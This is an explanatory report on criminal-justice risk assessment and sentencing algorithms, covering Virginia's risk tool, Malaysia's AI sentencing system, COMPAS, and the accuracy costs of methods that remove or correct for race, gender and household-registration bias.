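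The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent conviction and for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for these inputs:

- the type of offence and any additional offences
- recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier adult imprisonment
- age, sex, employment and marital status

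The score predicts whether a defendant will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for having been imprisoned five or more times as an adult. If the total is below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet is marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", but the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

Among defendants facing the same recommended prison sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be classified as low risk, even though the risk score does not use race. Earlier imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores.

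The tool was also a weak predictor. In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), a person with a new felony conviction had a higher score than a person without one only 58 percent of the time. For a more complex model with many more inputs, the figure was 59 percent.

### Do judges read the score?

Some judges pay little attention to risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. A 2010 law required the tool, which then took a decade to produce. The tool had little effect on sentencing, but it may have created extra work for probation staff and lengthened detention before trial.

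In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent risk assessment. Another 38 percent said they relied mainly on judicial experience, and one judge likened using the assessment to going to a psychic.

Only about 70 percent of defendants who appeared eligible for a risk score had one, although gaps in the data explain part of the shortfall. Staff at the state's sentencing commission said officials were less likely to complete the assessment when the prosecution and defence had already agreed on a specific sentence.

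### Do judges follow it?

Defendants just below and just above the cutoff are similar, except that only those below it get the recommendation. A sudden change in sentences at the cutoff therefore measures the recommendation's effect. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and that their sentences were about 23 percent longer (1.75 months, according to the paper's appendix).

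Judges still gave an alternative punishment to only 44 percent of the defendants for whom the tool recommended one. This rate does not measure the tool's influence, because some of these defendants would have avoided prison without the recommendation. The rate at which Dutch probation officers agreed with OxRec has the same limitation.

To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the tool's adoption, using about 65,000 cases. In the appendix, eligible defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point and their average sentence by 0.2 months, relative to ineligible defendants. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and reconvictions did not fall. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a tick as a reason to be harsher, so longer sentences for other defendants offset the shorter ones for low-risk defendants.

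Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports more favourable results from a study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of over 50,000 Virginia convictions. The tool's recommendation made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Overall incarceration could still have stayed the same if judges became harsher towards everyone else.

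Ho also credits the tool with reducing reoffending. When judges followed its advice not to imprison someone, about 14 percent of offenders reoffended, compared with about 26 percent when judges rejected that advice. But judges may have rejected the advice for people who seemed more likely to reoffend, so the comparison doesn't show that prison caused the difference.

A score can also help a judge justify a decision. Virginia's separate tool for sexual offences raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence for high-risk offenders, but Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that sentences for rape fell after the tool was introduced. Several judges had told the researchers that a low score offers some protection from public anger if the person reoffends. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges selectively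 cited scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions.

### Young defendants and racial gaps

The tool increased sentences for young people. After its adoption, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be in jail or prison, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 0.9 months.

In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations of full compliance, the relative increase in young defendants' chance of incarceration was larger, at 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on which sentences counted as compliance. Judges often regard young people as less blameworthy, while youth raises the risk score. Judges who overrode the score were therefore probably pursuing a different aim rather than simply predicting badly.

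The researchers found no clear statewide change in the racial gap in sentence length. Black defendants' sentences rose by an estimated 0.6 months relative to white defendants', but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.2 months to a rise of 1.4 months.

The other results suggest a small effect. If a low-risk label lowers the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points for everyone, and white defendants are 11 points more likely to get the label, the tool would widen the racial gap in incarceration by about 0.7 points (0.06 × 11). The study could not reliably detect a change that small.

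The effect may have been larger in some courts. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac looked separately at the judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff. In those judges' courts, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac call this analysis exploratory, and chance partly determines which judges appear most responsive.

It is also unclear whether stricter compliance would have helped Black defendants. In the simulations, the change in their sentences relative to those of white defendants ranged from a 7 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase, depending on the definition of compliance. Only the largest increase was statistically significant.

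### Who benefits when judges depart from the score?

The appendix also compares sentences for defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The table shows the appendix's coefficients converted to percentages.

| Defendant | Effect on the risk score | Sentence compared with similar defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | Higher | 23% shorter |
| Unemployed | Higher | 7% shorter |
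| Married | Lower | 7% shorter |
| Woman | Lower | 12% shorter |
| Black | Not an input | 12% longer |

Judges appear to have partly offset the higher risk scores that the tool gave young and unemployed defendants. Women and married defendants received lower scores, and judges were also more lenient with them than those scores implied.

The results for age and employment may partly reflect other inputs to the risk score. A 20-year-old and a 40-year-old can have the same score only if the older defendant has more points from other inputs, such as a longer criminal record. A judge who gave the younger defendant a shorter sentence might be responding to the record, not to age. Controlling for the recommended sentence reduces this problem but may not remove it.

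This does not explain the racial difference, because race adds no points to the risk score. Judges might have had other reasons to expect more reoffending by Black defendants, so Stevenson and Doleac added a second risk score that used race as a predictor. The difference stayed at about 12 percent. Unrecorded circumstances could still account for some of it.

Ho's study found a similar pattern for race. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, judges refused it more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms were about a month longer than those of similar white defendants. But the recommendations narrowed the gap between men and women, so a tool can reduce one disparity even when judges' use of it preserves another.

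Virginia later removed the socioeconomic inputs. Stevenson and Doleac report no evidence that racial disparities, sentence lengths or recidivism changed as a result.

In Kentucky, judges also followed lenient advice less often for Black defendants. They already saw risk levels when setting bail, and in June 2011 they began receiving recommendations not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendations raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Most of the difference arose because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, so a racial gap can grow even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

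### Poorer defendants

Court records cannot show what a judge would have done in the same case without a risk score. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) tested the effect of risk assessments by asking 340 American judges to choose sentences in fictional cases. They varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge received a risk assessment.

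The assessment, which was intended to make sentencing more consistent, made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Without a score, a judge may see poverty as a partial excuse for the crime. A risk assessment could shift the judge's attention to reoffending and make poverty look like a sign that the defendant will reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac similarly suggest that the assessment may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people.

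The direction of these effects is better established than their size. If the judges were evenly divided among the four versions, about 85 judges got each one. With imprisonment rates near 50 percent, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The judges also knew that nobody would serve the sentences.

Virginia's shorter sentences for unemployed defendants are consistent with the experiment by Skeem and colleagues. The Virginia result is a comparison of unemployed defendants with others who had the same score, while the experiment measured how adding a score changed judges' treatment of poor people. A judge could become harsher towards an unemployed defendant after seeing a high score and still be more lenient than towards others with that score.

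### A sentencing predictor that lawyers ignored

Lawyers, like judges, can decline to use a prediction. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave sentence prediction software to public defenders, whom American governments provide for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The public defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences.

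Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the software would help enough to justify the effort. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had about the case, even though it predicted better than they did. Ethical questions about the software's design also reduced trust.

One such question would be whether the predictor should include race. If local judges sentence Black defendants more harshly, including race could give a Black client a more realistic forecast to use in deciding whether to accept a plea offer. But it could also make an unfair sentence seem normal and lead the lawyer to recommend accepting an offer that should have been better.

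*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), based on interviews with fourteen American public defence practitioners, identifies cost, restrictive office norms, risks to confidentiality and poor tools as further obstacles to using AI. The practitioners thought AI was most useful for searching large volumes of digital evidence and least useful for courtroom representation and defence strategy. Sentence predictors inform defence strategy, so their low use is consistent with these views.

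### Chinese courts and language models

These studies cannot show how a Chinese judge would respond to a predicted sentence. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do, and a judge may depart from it because it doesn't account for blame. A prediction of eight months for Wang's scooter theft already reflects how earlier judges weighed blame, so the judge might have less reason to depart from it. The American studies also didn't examine hukou (household registration).

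Courts in Virginia and China also work differently. Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary, its legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, and most felony convictions follow guilty pleas, which give prosecutors considerable influence over sentences. Chinese judges face different pressures and might use predictions to protect themselves in a different way, such as by showing superiors that a sentence was ordinary.

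We can learn equally little from these results about language models. Virginia's tool gives the judge a ticked box and a total score from a fixed checklist, while a language model can propose a sentence length and write reasons for it. Those reasons might persuade a judge who would ignore a score alone, or they might reveal mistakes that lead the judge to reject the proposal. If a court automatically adopted the sentences a model proposed, judges could not reduce the model's biases or add their own.

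Researchers could partly answer this question by giving Chinese judges the same case with and without a model's proposed sentence, and varying whether the defendant's hukou (household registration) is local. This would show whether seeing the proposal narrows or widens any gap between the sentences judges give locals and outsiders, which testing the model alone cannot show.

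## Does removing a personal attribute make a model fair?

Deleting an attribute is the simplest way to stop a model from using it. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) quotes the press release for an American recidivism model whose developers left race out because "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race". Anyone with the list of inputs can check whether a developer left an attribute out. But other features may still carry information about the attribute, and deleting some attributes makes predictions worse for the group the deletion was meant to protect.

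### A penalty that survives deletion

Suppose a court sentences equal numbers of locals and migrants for the same offence, giving locals 24 months and migrants 27. A developer deletes hukou (household registration) but keeps a feature for casual work, which 80 percent of the migrants and 20 percent of the locals do. The judges paid no attention to the type of work. The most accurate prediction for each type of worker is the average of their past sentences:

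- casual workers: 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 24 = 26.4 months
- everyone else: 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 24 = 24.6 months

Most migrants get the higher figure, so their average is 0.8 × 26.4 + 0.2 × 24.6 = 26.04 months, while the locals' average is 24.96. The gap is now 1.08 months, or 36 percent of the original three.

Adding more proxies restores more of the gap between migrants and locals. The table shows the effect of adding other features that 80 percent of migrants and 20 percent of locals have, such as living in a dormitory, if the features are unrelated to one another within each group.

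| Proxies in the model | Migrants' average | Locals' average | Share of the gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.04 months | 24.96 months | 36% |
| 2 | 26.29 months | 24.71 months | 53% |
| 3 | 26.49 months | 24.51 months | 66% |

A model that reads the whole case description may find many more proxies than three.

Deleting hukou also moves part of the penalty onto other people. The model now predicts 26.4 months for a local who does casual work, although the judges gave such people 24. If hukou had stayed in the training data, the model would have learned that casual work made no difference. Statisticians call this error omitted variable bias.

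A model that never receives the defendant's hukou would pass a counterfactual test, because changing the hukou has no effect on its predictions. But the sentences it predicts still average a month longer for migrants than for locals.

The developer could delete casual work too. The model would then predict 25.5 months for everyone, which closes the gap partly by adding a month and a half to each local's predicted sentence. This reduces accuracy only slightly here because casual work had no influence of its own. Earlier convictions are harder to remove, since they may be correlated with a person's background and also affect the sentence lawfully. Neighbourhood and income in the Dutch tool OxRec raise a similar difficulty.

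### Leaving out gender can overstate women's risk

If women have fewer new arrests than men with the same criminal record, a recidivism tool that ignores gender will give both the same score, and the score will be too high for the women.

Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found this pattern in a 2016 study of 14,310 American federal offenders, which Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises. They studied the PCRA, the federal probation tool, which doesn't use gender as an input. Among people with a moderate score of 10 to 12 points, 37 percent of women and 52 percent of men reoffended. At the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be rearrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be rearrested for a violent crime.

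If men made up four-fifths of the people with moderate scores, the tool's single estimate for that group would be 49 percent. That would be 3 percentage points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women, because the average is closer to the rate for the larger group.

Women scored slightly lower than men on the PCRA, entirely because men had longer criminal histories. The difference in scores was too small to reflect how much less often women were rearrested.

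The PCRA also omits race, yet a given score meant about the same chance of arrest for Black and white offenders. Omitting an attribute therefore makes a score misleading only if the attribute would improve predictions based on the tool's other inputs.

Skeem and her co-authors recommend keeping the questions and interpreting the score separately for men and women. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, goes further by using a separate scale for each. One objection is that a man would face a higher estimate because of what other men do, and nobody chooses their gender. The researchers cite an argument that it may be fair to give women lighter sanctions for their lower risk, provided that men's sanctions stay proportionate to their offences and records. That argument would justify leniency towards women, but not harsher treatment of men whose estimate rises from 49 to 52 percent.

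Some of the difference could also come from policing, if police overlook women's offences more often than men's. But the difference was larger for violent crimes, which police are less likely to overlook, so policing probably doesn't explain all of it.

Officers use PCRA scores to help decide who needs intensive services, but the scores don't inform federal sentencing. Overestimating a woman's risk would therefore usually lead to closer supervision, not a longer sentence. The same error in a sentencing tool would be more serious.

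Research on young people has similar findings. *Comparing meters to yards*, using data on 241,596 young people from ten states, reports that tools advertised as gender-neutral frequently put girls in a higher category than their risk warrants. But the problem is not universal. Public Health Post's *Gendering Parole* describes a study of the IVVI, a parole questionnaire. Women in the study reoffended much less than men overall, but women and men rated high-risk had similar rates of violent and serious property offences. A history of several convictions and gang membership may predict reoffending equally well for both, even if a moderate score does not.

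### Taking race out of the other features

A developer can try to alter proxies instead of deleting them. Johndrow and Lum transform the features other than race until they carry no information about race. Their standard of fairness, statistical parity, requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every racial group.

For a single feature, such as the number of earlier offences, the formula is:

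adjusted value = F⁻¹(Fᵣ(x))

Fᵣ(x) is the person's position within their own racial group, and F⁻¹ gives the value at that position among all defendants. Suppose a Black defendant with four earlier offences and a white defendant with two are both at the 60th percentile of their racial groups. If the 60th percentile for all defendants is three offences, both receive an adjusted value of three.

Two complications make the full method longer:

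1. Many people have the same count. If 30 percent of a group have no earlier offences, the program gives each of them a random position between 0 and 30 percent. Johndrow and Lum repeated the procedure 50 times and averaged the results, so that nobody's prediction would depend much on one random draw.
2. Features can reveal race in combination even when each one alone does not. If Black defendants with long records were mostly young and white defendants with long records mostly old, age and record together would identify the group. After adjusting the first feature, the program therefore calculates each person's position on the next one among people of the same race with similar adjusted values so far.

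They tested this adjustment on ProPublica's data from Broward County, using age, sex, earlier adult offences and three counts of juvenile offences. All six features were related to race, and earlier adult offences had the strongest relationship. A model trained on them without race still predicted much higher risks for Black defendants. After the adjustment, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across racial groups.

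The adjustment barely changed overall accuracy. A person with a new arrest had a higher score than a person without one 72 percent of the time before the adjustment and 71 percent of the time afterwards. The drawback is easier to see in the results for each group, where anyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent counts as high-risk.

| Measure | Race omitted | Features also adjusted |
|---|---|---|
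| False positive rate, Black defendants | 24% | 18% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 13% | 22% |
| False positive rate, Hispanic defendants | 12% | 19% |
| High-risk people with a new arrest, Black | 71% | 75% |
| High-risk people with a new arrest, white | 67% | 63% |
| High-risk people with a new arrest, Hispanic | 66% | 65% |

The false positive rates moved closer together, mainly because the model mislabelled many more white and Hispanic defendants as high-risk. The method also moved the tool further from predictive parity. Among defendants labelled high-risk, the gap between Black and white defendants in the share with a new arrest grew from 4 percentage points to 12. Two years after Johndrow and Lum published, Barenstein found that these data contain too many people with new arrests, so the shares in the lower half of the table are probably too high.

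Johndrow and Lum don't regard the loss of predictive parity as decisive, because predictive parity depends on arrest data. They cite research showing that Black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate, but that police arrest Black users several times as often. Without good evidence that racial groups reoffend at different rates, they argue, a model should treat the groups as equal. This is a reasonable default for drug offences, but it is less convincing for offences where other evidence, such as victims' reports, shows a real difference. Equal predictions would then underestimate one group's risk and overestimate another's. The method also assumes that arrests measure reoffending equally well for everyone within a racial group, which is doubtful if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily.

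Another objection is that two people with identical records would receive different scores because of their race. In the example above, the Black defendant's four offences count as three, while a white defendant with four offences would rank higher among white defendants and might end up with six. The program also has to know every new defendant's race to adjust their record, so a court that adopted the method could not say that it ignored race, although it could say that its predictions were unrelated to race.

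### Did removing race change Malaysia's tool?

The developer of the AI sentencing system in Sabah and Sarawak said it had removed "race" from the system. Chandran (2022), in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, mentions no independent check of this claim. In a 2020 report she quotes, the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, called such measures valuable but said they "do not make the system perfect".

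The list of inputs that GovInsider published still included several possible proxies for race. Nationality may predict the ethnicity of foreign defendants fairly well, and employment may predict that of Malaysians to some extent. Whether these inputs restored a racial gap depends on whether judges had sentenced ethnic groups differently in the 2014–19 cases that the company used to train its model. If they had not, removing race would have changed little.

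No published account of the system reports how removing race affected its recommendations for each ethnic group. The developer could measure this by training the model with and without race on the same cases and comparing the average recommendation for each group. Researchers outside the courts would struggle to do this. In January 2020 the previous chief judge said that the courts would disclose the algorithm (Davidson, 2020, *Sarawak and Sabah courts to use AI to guide sentencing*). But Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise the system's basic components from a single judgment.

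Members of the courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam (2021, *Seeing Eye to AI*) that the system was meant to encourage consistency and discourage hugely different sentences for similar offences. A tool could do both and still be consistently harsher towards one ethnic group.

Any effect may also have changed as the system spread. In July 2021 the judiciary announced a phased introduction in Peninsular Malaysia. According to the University of Oxford's *Malaysia* (2026), the recommendations there are based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. Occupation and nationality may relate to ethnicity differently on the peninsula, so even a favourable test in Borneo would need to be repeated there.

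The Khazanah institute found that judges followed the recommendation in only a third of the cases it analysed, so a biased recommendation might not affect the sentence. But Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, told Chandran that young magistrates might accept the recommendation without question. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) announces a study of how Malaysian judges and magistrates view the tool, including whether they trust it. The study could help explain how much influence the tool has, though it wouldn't measure the effect of deleting race. Sanghvi, See and colleagues argue in *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (2022) that the tool's role should stay limited until someone proves it is unbiased.

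### Which differences do people think should count?

Fairness can also mean that similar people receive similar results. This standard, called individual fairness, requires deciding what makes two defendants similar. If one is 20 and the other is 60, an auditor has to decide whether the age difference could justify different risk labels.

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) put this question to 234 people in the United States. Each participant saw 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories. In every pair, the researchers' model had labelled one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants judged whether the difference was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group.

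| Information shown | Judgments that the difference was fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal history and age group | 58.5% |

None of the differences between the four groups was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. This doesn't show that people consider these attributes irrelevant. Participants might have ignored race because they thought it improper to mention. The researchers also paid a bonus for judgments that agreed with "common sense", which may have discouraged unusual answers. All the participants had a bachelor's degree, so they don't represent the American public.

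In 11 of the 13 written explanations that mentioned race, participants called the different labels unfair and gave race no weight. In 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, participants used it to defend the difference, often by arguing that a younger person was more likely to reoffend. Writing an explanation was optional, so these comments may not be typical.

When Nguyen and colleagues asked directly which features a model should use, the answers differed much more. Of the participants, 91.5 percent supported using criminal history, 35.5 percent age, 17.5 percent sex and 6.0 percent race. The low support for using sex conflicts with the PCRA results, although participants might have answered differently if they had known that a model that omits gender can overstate women's risk.

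The researchers conclude that a comparison of two defendants should consider age and sex but ignore race. Their experiment alone doesn't support that conclusion, since it found no significant difference between the three attributes. They rely mainly on legal and policy arguments, including a hypothetical case in which two defendants are identical except for race, and the tool labels the Black defendant high-risk and the white one low-risk. An auditor whose measure of similarity includes race may treat the defendants as different and miss the problem, while one whose measure ignores race would see that identical defendants received different labels.

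### Predicting with an attribute and auditing with it

The auditor in that example leaves race out when matching the defendants but needs it afterwards to see that the Black defendant received the harsher label. Similarly, a developer can withhold an attribute from a model but keep it in a separate file, where auditors can use it to compare results between groups.

The developer who deleted hukou from the model needed to know which defendants were migrants to calculate the remaining gap of 1.08 months. If the court had also erased hukou from its records, an auditor could see that casual workers received longer predictions, but not how much this affected migrants. The auditor would then have no basis for deciding whether to remove casual work from the model, adjust it or leave it alone.

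Keeping the attribute is risky, because a file that lists defendants' ethnicity could leak or be used for other purposes. Courts can reduce that risk by restricting access and auditing only a sample of cases. An auditor needs the attribute only after the predictions are complete and doesn't have to give it to the judge or the model, whereas Johndrow and Lum's method uses each new defendant's race to calculate a score.

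The PCRA had no field for gender, but Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp knew which offenders were women. Without that information, they would have seen a single rate for everyone instead of separate rates of 37 and 52 percent.

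## What do other corrections achieve, and what do they cost?

Developers can also reduce unequal results by reweighting the training data, training the model with a fairness condition, or adjusting its output. These methods usually lower the model's agreement with past sentences or arrests. Researchers disagree about whether that is a real loss, because the sentences and arrests may be biased.

### Reweighting the data

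Suppose the training data contain 100 people from group A, of whom 40 had a new arrest, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 did. Reweighting makes some people count for more than others, so that both groups appear to have the same base rate. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

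For members of group A with a new arrest, this is (0.5 × 0.35) / 0.2 = 0.875.

| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 people, weight 0.875 | 60 people, weight 1.083 |
| Group B | 30 people, weight 1.167 | 70 people, weight 0.929 |

Each group now counts as 35 people with a new arrest and 65 without one, so group membership by itself no longer predicts arrest. If group A actually reoffends more than group B, the model will underestimate group A's risk and overestimate group B's.

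### Adding a fairness condition to the training

A fairness penalty adds the gap between groups to the error that training reduces. Suppose again that judges give locals 8 months and migrants 11 for the same theft, and that 30 percent of defendants are migrants. If L and M are the predictions for locals and migrants, training minimises:

0.7 × (L − 8)² + 0.3 × (M − 11)² + λ × (M − L)²

The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table shows the error if 8 months was the right sentence for everyone and the judges' extra three months came from prejudice.

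| λ | Locals | Migrants | Error against judges' sentences | Error against 8 months for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 11 months | 0 | 2.70 |
| 0.21 | 8.45 months | 9.95 months | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| Very large | 8.9 months | 8.9 months | 1.89 | 0.81 |

The same penalty makes the model less accurate by one standard and more accurate by the other. It also lengthens the locals' sentences by up to 0.9 months.

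Adversarial training uses a second model instead of a fixed penalty:

1. The main model converts a case description into a list of numbers and uses them to predict the sentence.
2. The second model uses the same numbers to predict whether the defendant is a migrant.
3. Training adjusts the second model to improve its guesses. It adjusts the main model to predict sentences well while making those guesses worse.
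4. The process repeats until the second model does little better than chance.

The numbers that reveal a defendant's group may also contain information about the case that a court can lawfully use, which may help explain why this method lowered accuracy in *FairLex*.

### Group thresholds and public safety

A court can keep the same model and change the score at which it detains people. To detain equal shares of two groups, it sets separate thresholds so that the same percentage of each group scores above its threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of detaining Black defendants with at least a 20 percent risk of violent crime and white defendants with at least a 10 percent risk.

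They value a policy by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a cost *c* for each person detained. Detaining someone with risk *p* therefore adds *p − c*, and the best policy detains everyone whose risk is at least *c*, whatever their race. Separate thresholds for each group depart from this policy. With the thresholds above, a court might release 100 Black defendants with an 18 percent risk and detain 100 white defendants with a 12 percent risk. Detaining the first group instead of the second would prevent six more violent crimes with the same number of detentions.

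Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that if a court requires equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, setting a separate risk threshold for each group achieves them with the smallest overall loss. In data from Broward County, they found that fairness constraints could substantially reduce public safety, while a single threshold could produce stark racial disparities. They treated all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally costly, and left out long-term effects.

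It also assumes that the court knows each person's risk of committing a crime, but real tools estimate the risk of arrest. Suppose police make an arrest for 50 percent of violent crimes by Black defendants and 40 percent of those by white defendants. A 40 percent risk of committing a violent crime then appears as a 20 percent risk of arrest for a Black defendant and a 16 percent risk for a white one. To apply the same standard of crime risk to both groups, a court would need a different arrest-risk threshold for each, and using these thresholds would improve public safety.

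### Does fairness make COMPAS less accurate?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai base their case on this difference between arrests and crimes. They argue that race raises COMPAS scores, that common models enlarge the effect, and that correcting it need not make society worse off.

For the first claim, they compared Black people with similar people of other races in a dataset of 60,789 COMPAS scores. Weighting the groups to make them comparable gave an effect of 19 percent, and three matching methods gave 12 to 18 percent. A causal forest, which repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set, gave 12 percent.

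These estimates are causal effects only if the controls are adequate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai state that they controlled for criminal history, but their published list of variables, which includes sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, contains no measure of it. Black defendants in Broward were more likely to have earlier arrests, so some of the 12 to 19 percent may reflect their records. The list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the COMPAS score. Controlling for a consequence of the score could hide part of a real racial effect. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

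For the second claim, they trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the same data. COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk 2.07 times as often as others, and the new model did so 2.66 times as often. But the new model was trained to predict COMPAS's score, so the experiment shows that an imitation of COMPAS can exaggerate COMPAS's disparities, not that COMPAS exaggerated the disparities in arrest records.

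To test how fairness affects accuracy, researchers used software that trains a series of models with different weights and labels. They picked one that gave the low-risk label to nearly equal shares of each group, a condition called demographic parity. Accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 percent for Black people and from 81.9 to 78.2 percent for others. When they instead sought similar error rates, accuracy fell from 73.8 to 69.2 percent for Black people and rose from 80.4 to 81.7 percent for others.

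Those figures measure agreement with COMPAS's labels. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also compared the models' predictions with later arrest records for 621 Black people and 623 others. The table uses their counts.

| Constraint and group | High-risk labels, before | High-risk labels, after | Correct about new arrests, before | Correct about new arrests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, Black | 35% | 2% | 73% | 59% |
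| Demographic parity, others | 13% | 1% | 76% | 72% |
| Similar error rates, Black | 48% | 25% | 75% | 74% |
| Similar error rates, others | 22% | 10% | 78% | 78% |

The parity model treats the groups alike by labelling almost everyone low risk. It rated only 23 of 1,244 people high risk, so a court could get nearly the same result without a tool.

### Is rearrest the wrong yardstick?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. They cite estimates that Black people make up 29 percent of Americans arrested for drug offences but 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. If a constraint lowers Black people's scores by about as much as biased policing had raised them, the apparent errors correct for that bias.

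The logic is sound, but the size of the bias matters. In their test data, 42 percent of Black people and 29 percent of others had a new arrest. If the two groups reoffended equally often, police would have to be about one and a half times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as any other reoffender. That is plausible for drug offences. For violent crime, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on research that controls for poverty and neighbourhood crime rates. That research can help explain why arrest rates differ, but it doesn't show that the people a court assesses reoffend equally often.

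Before the parity constraint, the model gave a high-risk label to 55 of the 179 non-Black people who were later rearrested. Afterwards, it gave that label to only 8. Biased policing of Black people also cannot explain this drop. If police overlook many white offenders, the model missed even more reoffenders than these figures show.

The model with similar error rates is better evidence for their view, because its accuracy on new arrests barely changed. Across both groups, the number of people wrongly labelled high risk fell from 141 to 39, while the number labelled low risk who then had a new arrest rose from 151 to 261. Overall accuracy counts these two kinds of mistake equally. The change would still be worse for a court that feared missing a violent offender more than detaining a harmless person, and better for a court with the opposite priority.

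### Treating Black offenders' data as if they were white

Nobody can observe how often Black defendants would be arrested if police treated them like white defendants. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (Berk and Kuchibhotla, 2021) responds by making the treatment of white offenders the standard for everyone. Berk and Kuchibhotla used a random sample of 300,000 people at arraignment, an early court hearing, in one American city. They predicted whether each person would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months of release.

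They started with about 70 possible features and kept 21, mostly counts of current charges and earlier arrests for serious crimes. They dropped race, along with zip code, employment and marital status, which could act as proxies for it. They dropped juvenile records because youthful impulsiveness may not continue into adulthood. They also dropped arrests for minor crimes because police have more discretion over those.

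They then trained the model only on white offenders and weighted a missed violent offender eight times as heavily as a false alarm. Such a model cannot learn to treat Black offenders differently, but it can still give them higher scores if they have longer records or were first charged at a younger age.

To measure how much these differences mattered, Berk and Kuchibhotla reweighted the Black offenders in the test data. For each one, they used a separate model to estimate the probability *q* that a person with the same features was white, then weighted the offender by *q*/(1 − *q*). An offender with a *q* of 0.6 counted 1.5 times, and one with a *q* of 0.2 counted 0.25 times.

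| | White | Black | Black, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to have a violent arrest | 28% | 41% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 38% | 26% |
| False negative rate | 44% | 36% | 47% |
| Share of predicted violent arrests that occurred | 15% | 18% | 18% |

The last three rows are based on the paper's counts. These counts give a false negative rate of 44 percent for white offenders, but the paper reports 47 percent.

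The reweighted figures look fair, but reweighting changed no individual's prediction. The model still predicted violence for 41 percent of the actual Black offenders. Berk and Kuchibhotla acknowledge that the weighting at this stage helps explain the gap but does not correct it. It shows that differences in features, mainly current age and age at first adult charge, account for most of the gap.

For individual forecasts they used conformal prediction sets. Such a set contains every outcome that is reasonably consistent with the model's past errors. They built the sets as follows:

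1. For each person in the test data, subtract the predicted probability of a violent arrest from the actual outcome, which is 1 for an arrest and 0 for none. Someone with a prediction of 0.8 who was arrested scores 0.2.
2. Find the range that contains the middle 95 percent of these scores. Here it ran from −0.73 to 0.58.
3. For a new person, calculate the score for both possible outcomes and keep each outcome whose score falls inside the range.

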